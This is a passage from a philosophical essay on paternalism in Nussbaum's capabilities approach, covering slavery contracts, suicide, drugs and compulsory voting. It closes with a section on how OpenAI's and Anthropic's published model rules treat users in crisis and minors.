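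They also argue that the capability for self-respect can't be separated from the functioning, because it makes little sense to call someone capable of self-respect who has none. If so, securing the capability would mean securing the feeling. Their claim seems too strong. A man whom others have always treated well may despise himself for a year after betraying a friend, and it is natural to say that he could respect himself again. And in her entry, Nussbaum asks for the *social bases* of self-respect, such as equal laws and protection from discrimination, which a government can provide without checking how anyone feels.

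The rule against humiliation by the state survives these criticisms. It assumes only that people have equal status dignity, an idea that Formosa and Mackenzie themselves think people of many different outlooks could accept. But their distinction exposes a gap in Nussbaum's reasoning, because the items on her list describe what achievement dignity requires, while the penny scheme attacks status dignity. She can close the gap by saying that people are entitled to the conditions of a dignified life because they have equal status. What a citizen does with his penny doesn't change that status, so he can't release the government from its duty to respect it.

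Nussbaum's theory can't include a duty on citizens to respect themselves, because that duty would require a government to decide which lives and jobs are degrading, and her liberalism rules that out. Someone who prefers Formosa and Mackenzie's perfectionism could still defend the duty, but would have to explain why officials understood Wackenheim's dignity better than he did.

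## Choices that destroy a capability, and voting as a duty

Manuel Wackenheim could have stopped being thrown on any evening he liked, but a man who sells himself into slavery can't change his mind, because the contract takes away his power to make further choices. If a government respects his decision to sign, he has hardly any decisions left. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum discusses cases in which adults lose capabilities, which Claassen calls "capability surrender". Some of these people lose a capability without meaning to, and others give it up deliberately.

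### The man who is afraid of everyone

Nussbaum thinks a missing functioning is sometimes a sign that the capability has already gone. Suppose a man hasn't spoken to anyone except shop assistants for years. If he stays at home because he is afraid of everyone, he lacks the capability for affiliation, even though he has a telephone, kind neighbours and a chess club across the road, and a survey might record him as preferring his own company. His fear keeps him out of the chess club as effectively as a locked door would, and Nussbaum's entry on emotions includes not having one's emotional development blighted by fear and anxiety.

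Strictly speaking, this isn't an exception, because the man's isolation is only evidence that he lacks a choice, and the goal is to give him that choice. His doctor may still have to aim at a functioning for a while, since the usual treatment for such a fear is to do the frightening thing in small steps. But the man can understand what the treatment involves, so he can refuse it.

The inference from a missing functioning to a missing capability is easy to abuse. From outside, a hermit who lives alone to pray looks much like a man who lives alone because he is frightened of people, and an official who is sure that everybody wants friends may decide that she is ill. Robeyns's advice to presume that a gap in achievement reflects a gap in opportunity works best for large groups, where unusual tastes tend to average out. With one person, the official has to ask why she lives alone. The hermit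 can probably explain how solitude fits with the rest of her life, while the frightened man may say that he would like company if he could bear it. But some frightened people will insist that they like being alone, because that is easier than admitting their fear, and nobody can reliably tell them from hermits. A mistake does little harm if the government only offers help, but a great deal if it insists that people accept it.

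### Signing away a capability

Nussbaum's harder cases involve adults who, apparently without coercion, want to "sign away a major capability in a permanent way". *Policy Without Paternalism* (Begon 2013) lists Nussbaum's examples, which include slavery contracts, drug use, suicide by people who are depressed, sterilisation, risky medical procedures, female genital cutting, riding without a helmet and driving without a seat belt. In 2000 Nussbaum thought that interfering to protect the capability would often be justified in such cases.

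By 2011, Nussbaum was firm only about slavery. In *Creating Capabilities*, she says that virtually everyone who uses the approach would ban slavery, even if a majority favoured it. She treats hard drugs, organ sales and risky sports as matters of reasonable disagreement, which she mostly leaves to politics. She complains that the resulting compromises don't always make sense, since alcohol is extremely destructive but legal, while marijuana was mostly illegal when she wrote. She doesn't mention suicide there, but the entry on life in her list of capabilities asks that people be able to avoid dying prematurely, or before their lives are so reduced that they are not worth living. This leaves room for a dying person to say that her life has reached that point.

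Her reason for banning slavery also seems to have changed. In 2000 she treated slavery as one of several ways of losing a capability, but in 2011 she likened it to the penny scheme. This explains why she could relax her position on drugs while still wanting to ban slavery, since a heroin user may ruin his life without anyone gaining the standing of his owner.

A ban on giving up a capability is different from a requirement to use it. Under a ban on slavery contracts, a man may still work for the same employer for forty years and do everything he is told, as long as he can leave at any time. Compulsory schooling, by contrast, requires the child to do the reading. Begon takes Nussbaum's reluctance to let people give up capabilities as evidence that she cares about functionings. That seems wrong about slavery, where she can say that she is protecting the man's opportunities and has no view about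 what he should do with them.

If a government imposes the ban for his own good when he wants to sign, it is acting paternalistically, even though its goal is to protect a capability. Aiming only at capabilities usually leaves decisions to the person, but here Nussbaum can protect his future decisions only by overriding his present one.

### Choice now and choice later

The classic statement of this problem is in Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill generally opposed interfering with adults for their own good, but he thought that a contract to become a slave should be void. He argued that the reason for leaving a man's choices alone is respect for his liberty, and that a man who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free".

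Mill's argument is less decisive than it sounds. Hardly anyone would sell himself because he disliked freedom. He might do it to pay for his daughter's operation, and his reasons for doing so don't disappear because he gives up his liberty. Mill's argument does establish that freedom is at stake both in enforcing the contract and in refusing to enforce it. If the law enforces it, the man gets to make one decision today and loses thousands over the next thirty years, including the decision whether the contract was worth it.

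If a government considered only how many decisions people could still make, it would have to stop them from doing many ordinary things. Having a baby takes away most of a couple's free evenings for years, and they can't reverse the choice. A twenty-year-old who spends a decade training as a surgeon gives up most of the other careers she could have had. Mill limited his argument because he accepted that life constantly requires people to agree to some restrictions on their freedom. He didn't extend the argument to opium either, and he objected to the ban on importing it into China because he thought the ban infringed the buyer's liberty.

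Other philosophers have drawn broader conclusions from the ban on selling oneself into slavery. As the philosopher Andrew Sneddon explains, Gerald Dworkin took the ban to be justified paternalism and derived from it the principle that paternalism is acceptable only when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person concerned. Richard Doerflinger used the ban to criticise people who defend physician-assisted suicide by appealing to freedom. Both assume that the other cases are like slavery in the relevant ways, but several of Nussbaum's cases are not.

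Someone who sells a kidney usually goes on living normally with the other one, so she may not lose any central capability. Most countries also let people donate a kidney, which has the same effect on the body as selling one. So a ban on sales can't rest mainly on protecting the seller's capabilities. It needs a different argument, probably that nearly all the sellers would be poor and that buyers would take advantage of them.

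Hard drugs destroy capabilities, but a person who tries heroin only risks losing them, and many who try it never become dependent. For those who do, the thousandth dose may not be a free choice in the way the first was, which gives the state a reason to help them stop. It is a weaker reason to punish someone for taking the first dose, since that person may have understood the risk.

Suicide ends every capability, so Dworkin's principle seems to apply to it with special force, and it does when someone is in a crisis. Most people who survive a suicide attempt don't go on to die by suicide, and a severely depressed person often can't see that her view of her life will change. Stopping her protects choices that she will very probably be glad to have. A soft paternalist can also support stopping her, without weighing present choices against future ones, because a choice made in that state isn't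 substantially voluntary.

A woman with a few weeks to live and constant pain is in a different position, because there is much less future choice to protect. The comparison with slavery also fails because a slave may later want to leave and his master will stop him, whereas after an assisted death nobody is left whose wishes are being frustrated. There are serious objections to assisted dying, such as the pressure it might put on people who feel they are a burden, but they don't depend on its resemblance to slavery.

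### Refusing to help

Begon thinks a government can deal with most of these cases without paternalism. She takes her conditions for voluntary choice from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. A choice is voluntary if the person isn't coerced, knows the relevant facts, is in a clear emotional state, doesn't reason mistakenly and has thought carefully. A government may step in when a choice doesn't meet these conditions, but not because it dislikes what someone has chosen.

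Begon accuses Nussbaum of breaking the second half of this rule. Nussbaum lets people sacrifice important capabilities when she approves of the aim, as when parents give up their leisure or workers take jobs that damage their health, but she objects when the aim is to live as someone's slave. Begon infers that Nussbaum simply distrusts people to choose well. That is a little unfair, because the parents still have some leisure and will get more when the children grow up. But it is a good criticism of including sterilisation among the choices Nussbaum objects to. A woman sterilised at 20 may want children at 35, but Nussbaum's own list includes reproductive choice, which, as Begon says, should cover the choice never to have children.

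Begon then asks what is wrong with slavery if it isn't the slave's bad judgment. Monks and nuns let a rule govern almost every hour of their day, and nobody thinks the law should prevent it. The law also allows sterilisation, which is often irreversible. In Begon's view, slavery is worse because of what the master does. The slave could easily become free again, but the master profits from him and won't let him go.

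She relies on an argument by the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, about courts that refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts, to explain the state's part in this. A contract isn't purely private, because enforcing it takes judges and, if necessary, the police. Two people who exchange promises create duties to each other, but they don't oblige everyone else to help them whatever they have agreed. The community may refuse because it doesn't itself want to take part in exploitation, and refusing for that reason doesn't imply that the weaker party is incapable of running his life.

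Refusing to enforce the contract works very well for slavery. If no court will return a runaway, the man who signed is a servant who can stay as long as he likes or leave. Mill also wanted such contracts to be void. The man does lose the power to bind himself, and with it most of the price, because few people would pay much in advance for a worker who could leave at any time. If he needed the money for his daughter's operation, that loss matters to him, but it is a better argument for paying for the operation than for having the police bring him back.

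The state's refusal to help is much less useful in the other cases. Someone who buys heroin and takes it at home doesn't need a court to do anything, and neither do a patient and a doctor who have agreed on an assisted death. The Suicide Act 1961 decriminalised suicide in England and Wales but made assisting it a crime. A state that prosecutes a willing doctor is doing more than declining to take part, so it needs a further reason.

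Shiffrin's own example also raises a problem about motives. A park ranger stops a hiker from climbing a dangerous route. If he does it because he feels sorry for her husband, who might be left a widower, he is being paternalistic, since her marriage is her own business. If he does it because he doesn't want to rescue her, he is making a decision about his own work. The hiker is stopped in both cases. A government that pays for hospitals can nearly always give a reason like the ranger's second one, even when its real motive is like his first.

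When refusing to help isn't enough, Begon again appeals to voluntariness. She thinks many heroin users don't choose freely, because dealers profit from pressing them to buy. She would be willing to lift the ban if public clinics with no interest in gaining customers supplied the drug, along with full information about its effects. Clinics would remove the pressure from dealers, but addiction could still press users to continue. Begon could reply that an informed adult has accepted that danger in advance. The strength of this reply depends on how well anyone can understand addiction before experiencing it.

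She accepts the same conclusion about slavery, at least in theory. She says that if a truly voluntary market in slaves could exist, it should be legal. She doesn't expect one, because masters have too much to gain from coercion and poor people have too few alternatives. In practice, the state may presume that such contracts are involuntary and ban them all.

But she also suggests that any permissible contract might need a clause letting the slave leave, perhaps with a penalty, so that he keeps his capacity for choice. She admits that such a contract wouldn't meet all the conditions of slavery. This seems to concede a good deal to Mill, because the clause would be unnecessary if only the man's original decision mattered. Once his later wishes also count, even a strict opponent of paternalism has to decide how much weight to give them.

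### Compulsory voting

A citizen who stays at home on election day doesn't destroy her capability to vote, because she can vote next time. Nussbaum nevertheless wouldn't rule out compulsory voting if nothing else secured the capability. Compulsion can help secure it by affecting the people around her, even though forcing someone to vote doesn't in itself make her able to. An employer who won't give his staff an hour off, or a husband who thinks politics is for men, is in a weaker position to stop her if the law requires her to vote. The state also has to put a polling station within her reach before it can reasonably fine her.

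On this argument, voting protects a woman's own opportunity, and compulsion is a last resort. If her employer is the obstacle, a government could hold elections at weekends. If her husband is, a postal vote may not help, because he can fill it in for her, but a legal duty to appear in person might.

Claassen adds an argument that does not involve obstacles. If almost nobody votes in an election, the result has little authority, and the few who do vote no longer have a real opportunity to take part in governing themselves. He calls this "capability participation". Because one person's capability then depends on other people's functioning, a government that wants to secure the capability may have to require the functioning.

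Compulsion gets people to the polls. In Australia, about 59% of registered voters took part in the 1922 federal election. Parliament made voting compulsory in 1924, and turnout at the next election, in 1925, was about 91%. The Netherlands required voters to report to a polling station until 1970. Turnout there was about 95% in the 1967 general election and 79% in 1971, the first general election without the rule. Since 1994 it has stayed between about 73% and 82%.

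Neither country had a comparison group, but changes of 32 and 16 percentage points between one election and the next are too large to be explained by an exciting campaign or bad weather. The figures don't show that anyone's capability changed. Dutch polling stations were still open to voters in 1971, and most of those who stopped going had probably been able to vote before and preferred not to. Dutch elections didn't collapse. Claassen's argument is sound in principle, but it would justify compulsion only at a turnout well below 79%, and probably below the 59% that Australia reached without it.

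A better argument for compulsory voting in a country like the Netherlands is that when voting is optional, poorer and less educated citizens tend to vote less, which gives politicians less reason to care about them. A cleaner who doesn't vote may be content with her decision, but she has slightly weakened the position of every other cleaner. Compulsory voting would make her vote partly for their sake, so it would be more like requiring her to pay taxes than requiring her to wear a seat belt.

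Nussbaum blurred this distinction in her 2000 book by suggesting that a government that makes people pay taxes and obey the law requires them to show concern for others, and so promotes affiliation as a functioning. Begon replies that someone who pays his taxes resentfully isn't showing concern for anyone. The state overrides his choice in order to keep an institution going, without claiming to improve his life. The same is true of a bored man who votes to avoid a fine.

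Anyone who defends compulsory voting by appealing to other people's interests has to show that abstaining harms them, and critics doubt that it does. They argue that a non-voter is not a free rider like someone who travels on a bus without paying, because she uses up nothing and her absence makes everyone else's vote count for slightly more. If she knows nothing about the candidates, the other voters may even prefer her to stay at home. These replies are convincing about one abstainer but less so about a whole group that has stopped voting. A government could also try to win those people back, though, by giving them something to vote for.

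Claassen's reasoning could also apply to many practices besides elections. A village choir needs singers, and a minority language dies if too few people speak it, yet hardly anyone would make singing compulsory. The argument supports a legal duty only if people are owed the practice as a matter of justice and volunteers won't keep it going. Elections clearly meet the first condition, but in most democracies enough people seem to vote voluntarily to sustain them.

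Where the argument does apply, it allows exemptions for people like the Amish, because an election needs many voters but doesn't need any particular person to vote. Australian law accepts a religious duty not to vote as a valid reason for abstaining, and this hasn't made the country's elections worse.

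## What the exceptions have in common and where they differ

A father who feeds his baby and a government that fines citizens for not voting both care about what someone actually does or is, not only what that person could do. They have little else in common. The father acts for the baby, who can't choose, and will stop when the child can look after himself. The government compels people who are able to decide, mostly for the sake of other citizens, and may do so indefinitely.

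Claassen sorts the exceptions he finds in Nussbaum's work into five categories: capability training, capability support, capability surrender, capability participation, and the absence of voluntary choice, which covers small children and adults who can't make a particular decision.

| Case | Claassen's category | Whose interest | Can the person choose? | What the functioning is for | Means | When it ends |
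|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding a small child | Absence of voluntary choice | The child's | No | Itself | Parents decide | As the child learns to decide |
| Care for an adult who can't make a decision | Absence of voluntary choice | The adult's | Not in this matter | Itself | A guardian or carer decides | When she can decide, perhaps with help; for some people, never |
| Compulsory schooling | Training | The child's, largely as a future adult | Partly, and more with age | A capability | Years of compulsion | At the school-leaving age |
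| Rules about adults' health | Support | The adult's | Usually | Other capabilities | Anything from leaflets to fines | No natural end |
| Refusal to enforce slavery contracts | Surrender | The person who would sign | Sometimes | No functioning required; protects future choices | Courts decline to help | Never |
| Compulsory voting | Participation | Mostly other citizens' | Yes | A capability that citizens share | A small fine | When enough people would vote anyway |
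| Respectful treatment by the government | None | Every citizen's | Yes, but it makes no difference | Itself | A rule for officials | Never |

Parents and governments want a functioning for its own sake only when the person can't choose or when the duty falls on officials. In other cases, the usual defence is that the functioning protects a capability, either the person's own or someone else's. Someone can therefore defend compulsory schooling without claiming that reading belongs in every good life.

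Dignity fits none of the categories well. The closest is surrender, because a citizen who keeps his penny seems to be giving up a claim to respect. But he loses nothing permanently, since he could hand back the next penny. The government would also be wrong to humiliate him even if it did so only once and he soon forgot about it.

The cases also differ in whether anyone can tell when the exception should end. Children grow up, and a school-leaving age is at least a rough guess at when that happens. A voting law is harder to judge because high turnout under compulsion doesn't show how many people would vote without it. The Dutch found out only by abolishing compulsory voting. Rules about adults' health have no end point because adults can always neglect their health.

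### Only one category is soft paternalism

A soft paternalist interferes only when a choice isn't substantially voluntary. A simple test is to imagine a competent adult who knows the facts, is under no pressure and still refuses. If the reason for interfering disappears for that person, the interference was soft paternalism.

Where the exception rests on a lack of voluntary choice, the reason for aiming at the functioning disappears once the person can choose. Carers may decide about a man's operation when he can't understand it, but once he can, with or without help, they have to accept his answer.

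In the other categories, the reason to intervene remains even when people understand what they are choosing. A woman who knowingly lets her reading fade could still preserve it with practice. A diabetic who understands that he may go blind needs his sight as much as one who doesn't. A clear-headed father who sold himself to pay for his daughter's operation would still lose his freedom. Anyone who overrides these people for their own good is a hard paternalist. Claassen's category of surrender also includes people who have lost a capability through fear or depression. A soft paternalist can help them, but only because their choices aren't fully voluntary.

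The reason for compulsory voting also survives, but a law meant to protect elections isn't paternalistic, even softly. It would be paternalistic if the government's real reason were that citizens misjudge what their votes are worth to them. Begon adopts Shiffrin's definition of paternalism, which centers on distrust of a person's judgment, so the same law could be paternalistic in one country and not in another.

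Compulsory schooling looks like soft paternalism only because children are immature, not because they need practice. If children were mature, requiring them to attend school would be like a government requiring forty-year-olds to take reading lessons.

Nussbaum can therefore make exceptions for small children and for adults who can't decide for themselves without weakening her argument from respect. Any exception that binds a competent adult needs either a reason strong enough to outweigh that adult's choice or a reason that concerns other people.

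### How far the reasons spread

Nussbaum presents the promotion of functionings as exceptional, but Claassen thinks that three reasons for it (training, support and participation) apply to nearly every item on her list. He worries that a government that acted on them consistently would be promoting functionings most of the time.

Practice matters to many capabilities. Brune (2018), in *Capabilitarianism without Paternalism?*, lists reading, arithmetic, swimming, dancing, keeping up friendships, solving legal cases and drafting political programmes, all of which people learn by doing them, at first badly. He adds that the link between practice and capability lasts into old age, and cites research from Germany and Austria on adults who once learned to read and write but lost the skill through long disuse. For capabilities of this kind, he argues, Nussbaum can't avoid paternalism by separating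 capability from functioning.

He also thinks nobody can tell how far a person has developed a capability without looking at what she does with it. A government that promised every adult adequate literacy would have to see adults reading to know whether it had kept its promise.

The support argument extends to other cases at least as easily. Poor sleep impairs thinking, a lack of friends harms health, and a lack of savings can keep people from leaving a job or a husband. The participation argument applies wherever one person's opportunity depends on what others do. For example, a free press needs readers. Nussbaum holds that a free press should continue even if some women see no value in it, but a strict advocate of the participation argument might also require those women to read newspapers.

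A few entries on the list don't fit this pattern. People don't keep their bodily integrity by practising it. Nussbaum also points out that play is no longer really play when someone enforces it, and much the same is true of affection. A government can build a playground or subsidise a dance hall, but it can't produce play or affection by ordering them.

The reasons do spread, as Claassen says, but a reason to want a functioning justifies government action only if people wouldn't achieve it anyway. Most adults in a literate country read every day because they want to know when the bus comes or what their sister has written. Brune's evidence that some adults fall out of practice is a reason to find those adults and offer them help. It doesn't show that the capability and the functioning are inseparable, since a woman who last swam in August can still swim in November. A government that wants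 to know how well its citizens read can test a sample of volunteers.

Support is the more serious problem because, in ordinary life, many people sleep too little, drink too much, eat badly and let friendships lapse, and each of these does some damage to another capability on the list. If such damage is always enough to justify making the functioning a goal, exceptions could become the rule.

### What could hold the exceptions back

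Claassen thinks the outcome depends on three further choices in a capability theory: how high the thresholds are, how long the list is, and how responsible people are for capabilities they lose through their own decisions.

Lower thresholds help most with training. If adequate literacy means being able to follow a letter from the tax office, most adults will stay above the threshold without trying, but far more would fall below it if it meant being able to enjoy a long novel. Lower thresholds help less with health, because a diabetic who goes blind may lose much of several capabilities at once.

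But lowering the threshold could leave a woman who badly wants reading lessons with no right to them, because the threshold determines what people can claim as well as what a government might press on them. A capability theorist could avoid this by using two thresholds. Begon notes that Nussbaum's work has a higher threshold, for what citizens can expect from their governments, and a lower one, for what all human beings are owed. A government could offer opportunities up to a high threshold and insist on functionings, if at all, only up to a much lower one.

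Shortening the list of protected capabilities would do little to solve the problem. Claassen and the philosopher Marcus Düwell favour protecting only the capabilities that people need for agency, an idea they take from the philosopher Alan Gewirth. They ask why an imagined "Humourless Warrior", who sees no value in jokes or games, should pay for other people's opportunities to play. But taking play off the list would remove an item that hardly anyone wants to enforce, while health, education and political participation, which cause nearly all the difficulties, would be on almost any list. A list built around agency might even strengthen the argument from support, since each capability would be there because people need it to do other things.

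Holding adults responsible for their own losses, as most liberals already do, removes much of the pressure to require functionings from them. A government can say that it has done its part if it has kept evening classes open and free, or if it has provided a clinic near a diabetic who never visits it.

Holding people responsible for their choices can also be harsh. Bert, the reckless motorcyclist in Fleurbaey's example, had the chance to buy insurance, and a theory that held him fully responsible would deny him a cheap operation and leave him in a vegetative state. Robeyns's doubt matters here too, because officials often can't find out why someone made a bad decision. The better policy is to let people make their own mistakes and still help them afterwards, even when the mistake was clearly theirs. But taxpayers who keep paying for the consequences may start asking for compulsion again.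 Holding people responsible also doesn't solve low turnout, because when too few people vote for an election to work, those who did vote lose out too.

Claassen also observes that a government can promote a functioning without compelling anyone, by advertising, subsidising or rearranging the options. This may be the most useful point of all in cases involving adults. A campaign that encourages parents to read to their children aims at a functioning but leaves parents free to watch television instead. Mild means limit the burden of each exception, but not the number of exceptions. A government that gently encouraged its citizens to sleep, exercise, vote, sing and see more of their friends would coerce nobody, yet it would be trying to influence how they spent the whole day. Some people would find that oppressive, and a pluralist would ask whose idea of a good life the government was promoting.

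### Carter's dilemma

In *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, Ian Carter describes how capability theorists waver between avoiding paternalism and caring about results. He thinks the trouble starts there, before anyone makes an exception. Nussbaum's changing position on health is a good example of this wavering.

Removing the exceptions wouldn't satisfy him, because he finds some paternalism even in the least paternalistic of the three accounts he distinguishes of how functionings and capabilities are related. That account drops any concern with whether people achieve valuable functionings, but in a passage Begon quotes, he argues that a theorist who holds it still has to consult a list of valuable functionings to decide which capabilities count. He takes Nussbaum's principle that people are ends in themselves to mean that each person is a source of ends, someone who sets her own goals.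 On that reading, a government doesn't fully respect her if it has already decided which goals deserve support.

Carter would remedy this by valuing freedom as such, whatever the options contain. Begon cites Carter's example of a person who needs an operation to move around. Carter would rather the government gave people money, as far as possible, so they could choose which capability to buy.

The dilemma is real, but the charge that a list is paternalistic seems too strong. Suppose the patient asks for the cost of the operation in cash, to buy a violin. If officials refuse because they think it foolish to prefer music to walking, they are substituting their judgment for his. But they may refuse because his fellow citizens owe him a way to get about, not a violin. That is a judgment about what other people should have to pay for, and he can still save up for the violin or turn down the operation.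 Begon similarly replies that people can have a claim to freedom in their health care without having a claim to spend the same money on anything they like.

Carter also holds that any reasons capability theorists have for rejecting his view come from outside the capability approach. That may be true if the approach is only the idea that opportunities matter. It is less convincing for Nussbaum's theory, whose list of capabilities is meant to separate the freedoms people can claim from the trivial and harmful ones.

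### Begon's capabilities to control

Begon agrees with Carter that Nussbaum relies too heavily on a list of valuable functionings, but she wants to repair the list and keep it. She first objects that the list fits some people badly. It includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction and the ability to imagine another person's situation. Some asexual people can't experience sexual satisfaction because they feel no sexual desire, and some autistic people find it very hard to imagine what others are going through. Many of them consider their lives perfectly good.

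Nussbaum could offer them a treatment and let them decline it. Begon objects to the reason for this offer, not to the offer itself, which some people would welcome. Nussbaum would be offering the treatment because she thinks a dignified life requires the missing ability. That reason implies that people who decline will go on living without dignity, which is insulting even if they are free to decline.

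Begon proposes that people should agree on the areas of life that each person ought to control, rather than the functionings each person ought to be able to achieve. The capability for health would then be the real opportunity to decide what state of health to aim for and to achieve it, even if most people would call the result unhealthy. A celibate, a religious conservative and a believer in free love disagree about sex, but each can want control over that part of life. A deaf person would have equal claims to a cochlear implant, if she wanted one, and to interpreters and visible traffic signals. Nobody would have to assume that hearing was better.

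Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, argues that a person has control only if she chooses voluntarily, her choice settles the matter whatever she chooses, and her control doesn't depend on anyone's favour. Philip Pettit, a philosopher of freedom, imagines a rich ruler who generously pays for his country's hospitals and schools. The people get treatment and education but control neither, because he could change his mind. In some matters, such as whether a town should eradicate malaria, nobody can have individual control without taking it from others. Begon thinks the residents should decide such matters together, and that a health department shouldn't impose even a beneficial change without consulting them.

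Carter could reply that Begon also has a list. She concedes that anyone who picks out important areas of life has to think about the valuable things people do in them. She argues, however, that each area contains many functionings, open to revision, and that no single one is necessary to a good life. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of perfectionism and would make the list easier to accept for people who now feel excluded by it.

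In practice, Begon's proposal often comes close to Nussbaum's. Nussbaum would also pay for interpreters, because deaf people need them for education and friendship. They disagree when someone wants what most people regard as harm. Begon would let a consenting adult have a healthy limb removed or undergo genital cutting, and she would have government support some of these choices, not just tolerate them. Someone could accept her view about deafness and still think that surgeons with limited time should treat other patients first.

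### The exceptions under each proposal

Neither proposal changes much for small children. A toddler's choices don't meet Begon's conditions for voluntary choice, and valuing freedom as such gives parents a reason to raise a child who will have many options later. Both points support more schooling for the Amish girls in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, whose training prepared them for little besides running a household.

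Begon accepts that a preference can settle a matter without any active choice, as when doctors give an unconscious patient a treatment because she would have chosen it. That works for a man who can no longer decide because of dementia, if his family remembers his opinions. It doesn't work for Sesha Kittay, who has never had a preference about dentistry. Money wouldn't help her either, because someone else would have to spend it. Her carers still have to aim at her being well.

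Both proposals would end any pressure on competent adults to be healthy. Carter would give the diabetic money where possible, while Begon would offer him a choice of treatments, including none. Helmet laws for trained adult riders would also end, because a rider can control whether his own head is protected without taking control from anyone else, which he can't do with a town's mosquitoes.

Begon and Carter might disagree about whether people may surrender a capability. Begon thinks that control over one's life needn't include keeping that control, so people may give up options permanently, as they do when they choose sterilisation. It isn't obvious what Carter's view implies. Letting a man sign a slavery contract respects one free choice, while stopping him preserves thousands of later ones, and someone who values freedom as such has to decide whether the number of choices matters.

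Compulsory voting would take away one of a citizen's options, staying at home, and Carter would see no special value in the vote to make up for that loss. Begon has a stronger reason to worry about turnout, because elections are how people control the things they can only control together. She could probably accept a voting law that the citizens had adopted, if elections were at risk without it.

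Both of them have trouble with dignity. The penny scheme adds an option, so a theorist who values options whatever they contain has no immediate reason to reject it. Begon wants a person's choice to count regardless of its content, and the citizen who keeps his penny has made a choice. She could reuse her argument against slavery contracts, that a community may refuse to take part in something degrading. This seems the right answer, but it is a rule about how officials may behave and doesn't follow from any definition of capability.

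### Conditions for a defensible exception

Carter and Begon would drop nearly all the exceptions that override competent adults for their own good and keep the ones for people who can't choose. A soft paternalist would do the same without redefining capabilities. Two rules in the table need little support from theories of paternalism, because they govern what the state itself does. A government doesn't require any functioning from anyone when it refuses to humiliate its citizens or to send police to return a runaway who signed a slavery contract.

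The other exceptions require something of a person or decide something for her. The defensible ones meet these conditions:

1. The person can't make this decision, even with help, or the requirement mainly protects other people. A helmet law for trained adults fails here, whatever else there is to say for it.
2. Offering the opportunity isn't enough. A baby can't take up an offer of food, but an adult can take up an offer of evening classes. Dutch elections kept going on voluntary votes, so a new voting law there would fail.
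3. The loss would be serious and hard to reverse, as it is when a child is malnourished or never learns to read.
4. No milder means would work, and the person keeps as much choice as possible. Pupils can choose among healthy lunches, and Australia can excuse people whose religion forbids them to vote.
5. The exception ends when the reason for it does. Where the reason will last for life, as it will for Sesha Kittay, someone other than the carer regularly checks how the person is doing.

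## How AI developers treat minors and users in crisis

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, generally wants its models to do what users ask. Its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how the models should behave, ranks instructions by how easily users can override them. OpenAI puts as many instructions as it can in the rank that is easiest to override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". If someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, OpenAI wants the reply to leave the decision to that person.

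Neither users nor outside developers can change OpenAI's highest-ranked rules, which it calls root. Many of these rules concern crimes or danger to other people, but a few protect users from themselves. OpenAI also has stricter rules for teenagers. It defends all of these on grounds of safety and developmental science, not capability theory, but several resemble the exceptions that Nussbaum makes.

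### Users in crisis

One example in OpenAI's Model Spec is a person who has lost a job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope, perhaps only to tie a mattress to a car. OpenAI wants the reply to express concern and suggest professional help or a crisis line, and it counts simply answering the question as a mistake. The root rule is that the assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm, and it covers hints as well as plain statements. The closest of Nussbaum's exceptions is her concern in 2000 about suicide by depressed people. OpenAI's rule is broader because it applies whether or not the user is depressed and makes no exception for someone who is dying.

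Another example, closer to temporary incapacity, is a user who hasn't slept for two nights, feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. OpenAI's preferred reply lists no flights and suggests rest and a talk with a professional or someone the user trusts. A soft paternalist could accept this for the same reason he would hold back the man at the damaged bridge. But the evidence is thinner than the Mental Capacity Act would require, since a chatbot has only a few typed lines to go on. The refusal restricts the user very little, though, because he can still book the flight on an airline's website.

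The measures in the other examples are also mild. If a user calmly reports that newscasters can read his thoughts, the assistant should gently question the idea. If he is also distressed, it should suggest that he talk to a clinician or someone he trusts. If a user is frightened of a stranger outside the house, OpenAI wants the assistant to recommend calling emergency services, and considers it overstepping for the assistant to announce that it is calling the police itself.

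Most of these rules govern the assistant's own conduct, much as a rule against humiliating citizens governs a government's. One root rule comes closer to setting a goal, because it tells the assistant to try proactively to prevent imminent harm. If a user's camera shows him working under unsteady scaffolding, the assistant should warn him even though he hasn't asked, but if he leaves a pan on a lit stove, it should say nothing until there is smoke.

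Another root rule bars the assistant from any relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". An adult who says she is falling in love with ChatGPT should get a warm reply, but not one that suggests an exclusive bond. The rule resembles Nussbaum's concern about people who unintentionally lose the capability for affiliation. It goes a little further by also protecting the desire for company, since someone who no longer wants company may still be able to find it.

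OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two later revisions of the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. Both mainly concern teenagers, and the notes mention no change to the rules on self-harm, mania or real-world ties.

### How many users are in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Based on ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, the Australian Psychological Society put the numbers at about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

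These figures are based on what people typed, not on diagnoses. They omit people who hide their plans and may include some who were only writing fiction.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced replies that fell short of its standard by 65 to 80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives test results from before and after the update. The share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 77% to 91% on prompts about suicide and from 27% to 92% on prompts about psychosis.

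That is a large improvement, but OpenAI wrote the rules and reported the results itself. The tests also measure ChatGPT's replies, not their effects on users, so they can't establish that anyone was safer. Even if only one in a hundred of those 1.2 million people got a bad reply, that would be 12,000 people a week.

### Anthropic's rules for Claude

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its chatbot Claude, which explains how the model should behave and why. The company wants Claude to care about users' long-term well-being without being paternalistic. If a person wants help with something legal that endangers only himself, Claude should weigh his welfare against his autonomy and generally favour his autonomy, so it would probably answer the customer who wants raw milk.

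Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict it in many ways, but they can't stop it from referring people to emergency services or giving basic safety information when someone's life is at risk.

Anthropic deals with minors mainly by requiring users of its Claude app to be at least 18, though minors may still reach Claude through other companies' products. Anthropic tells Claude to take into account any signs that a user is a minor, but warns it against guessing someone's age from inconclusive evidence.

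### ChatGPT for teenagers

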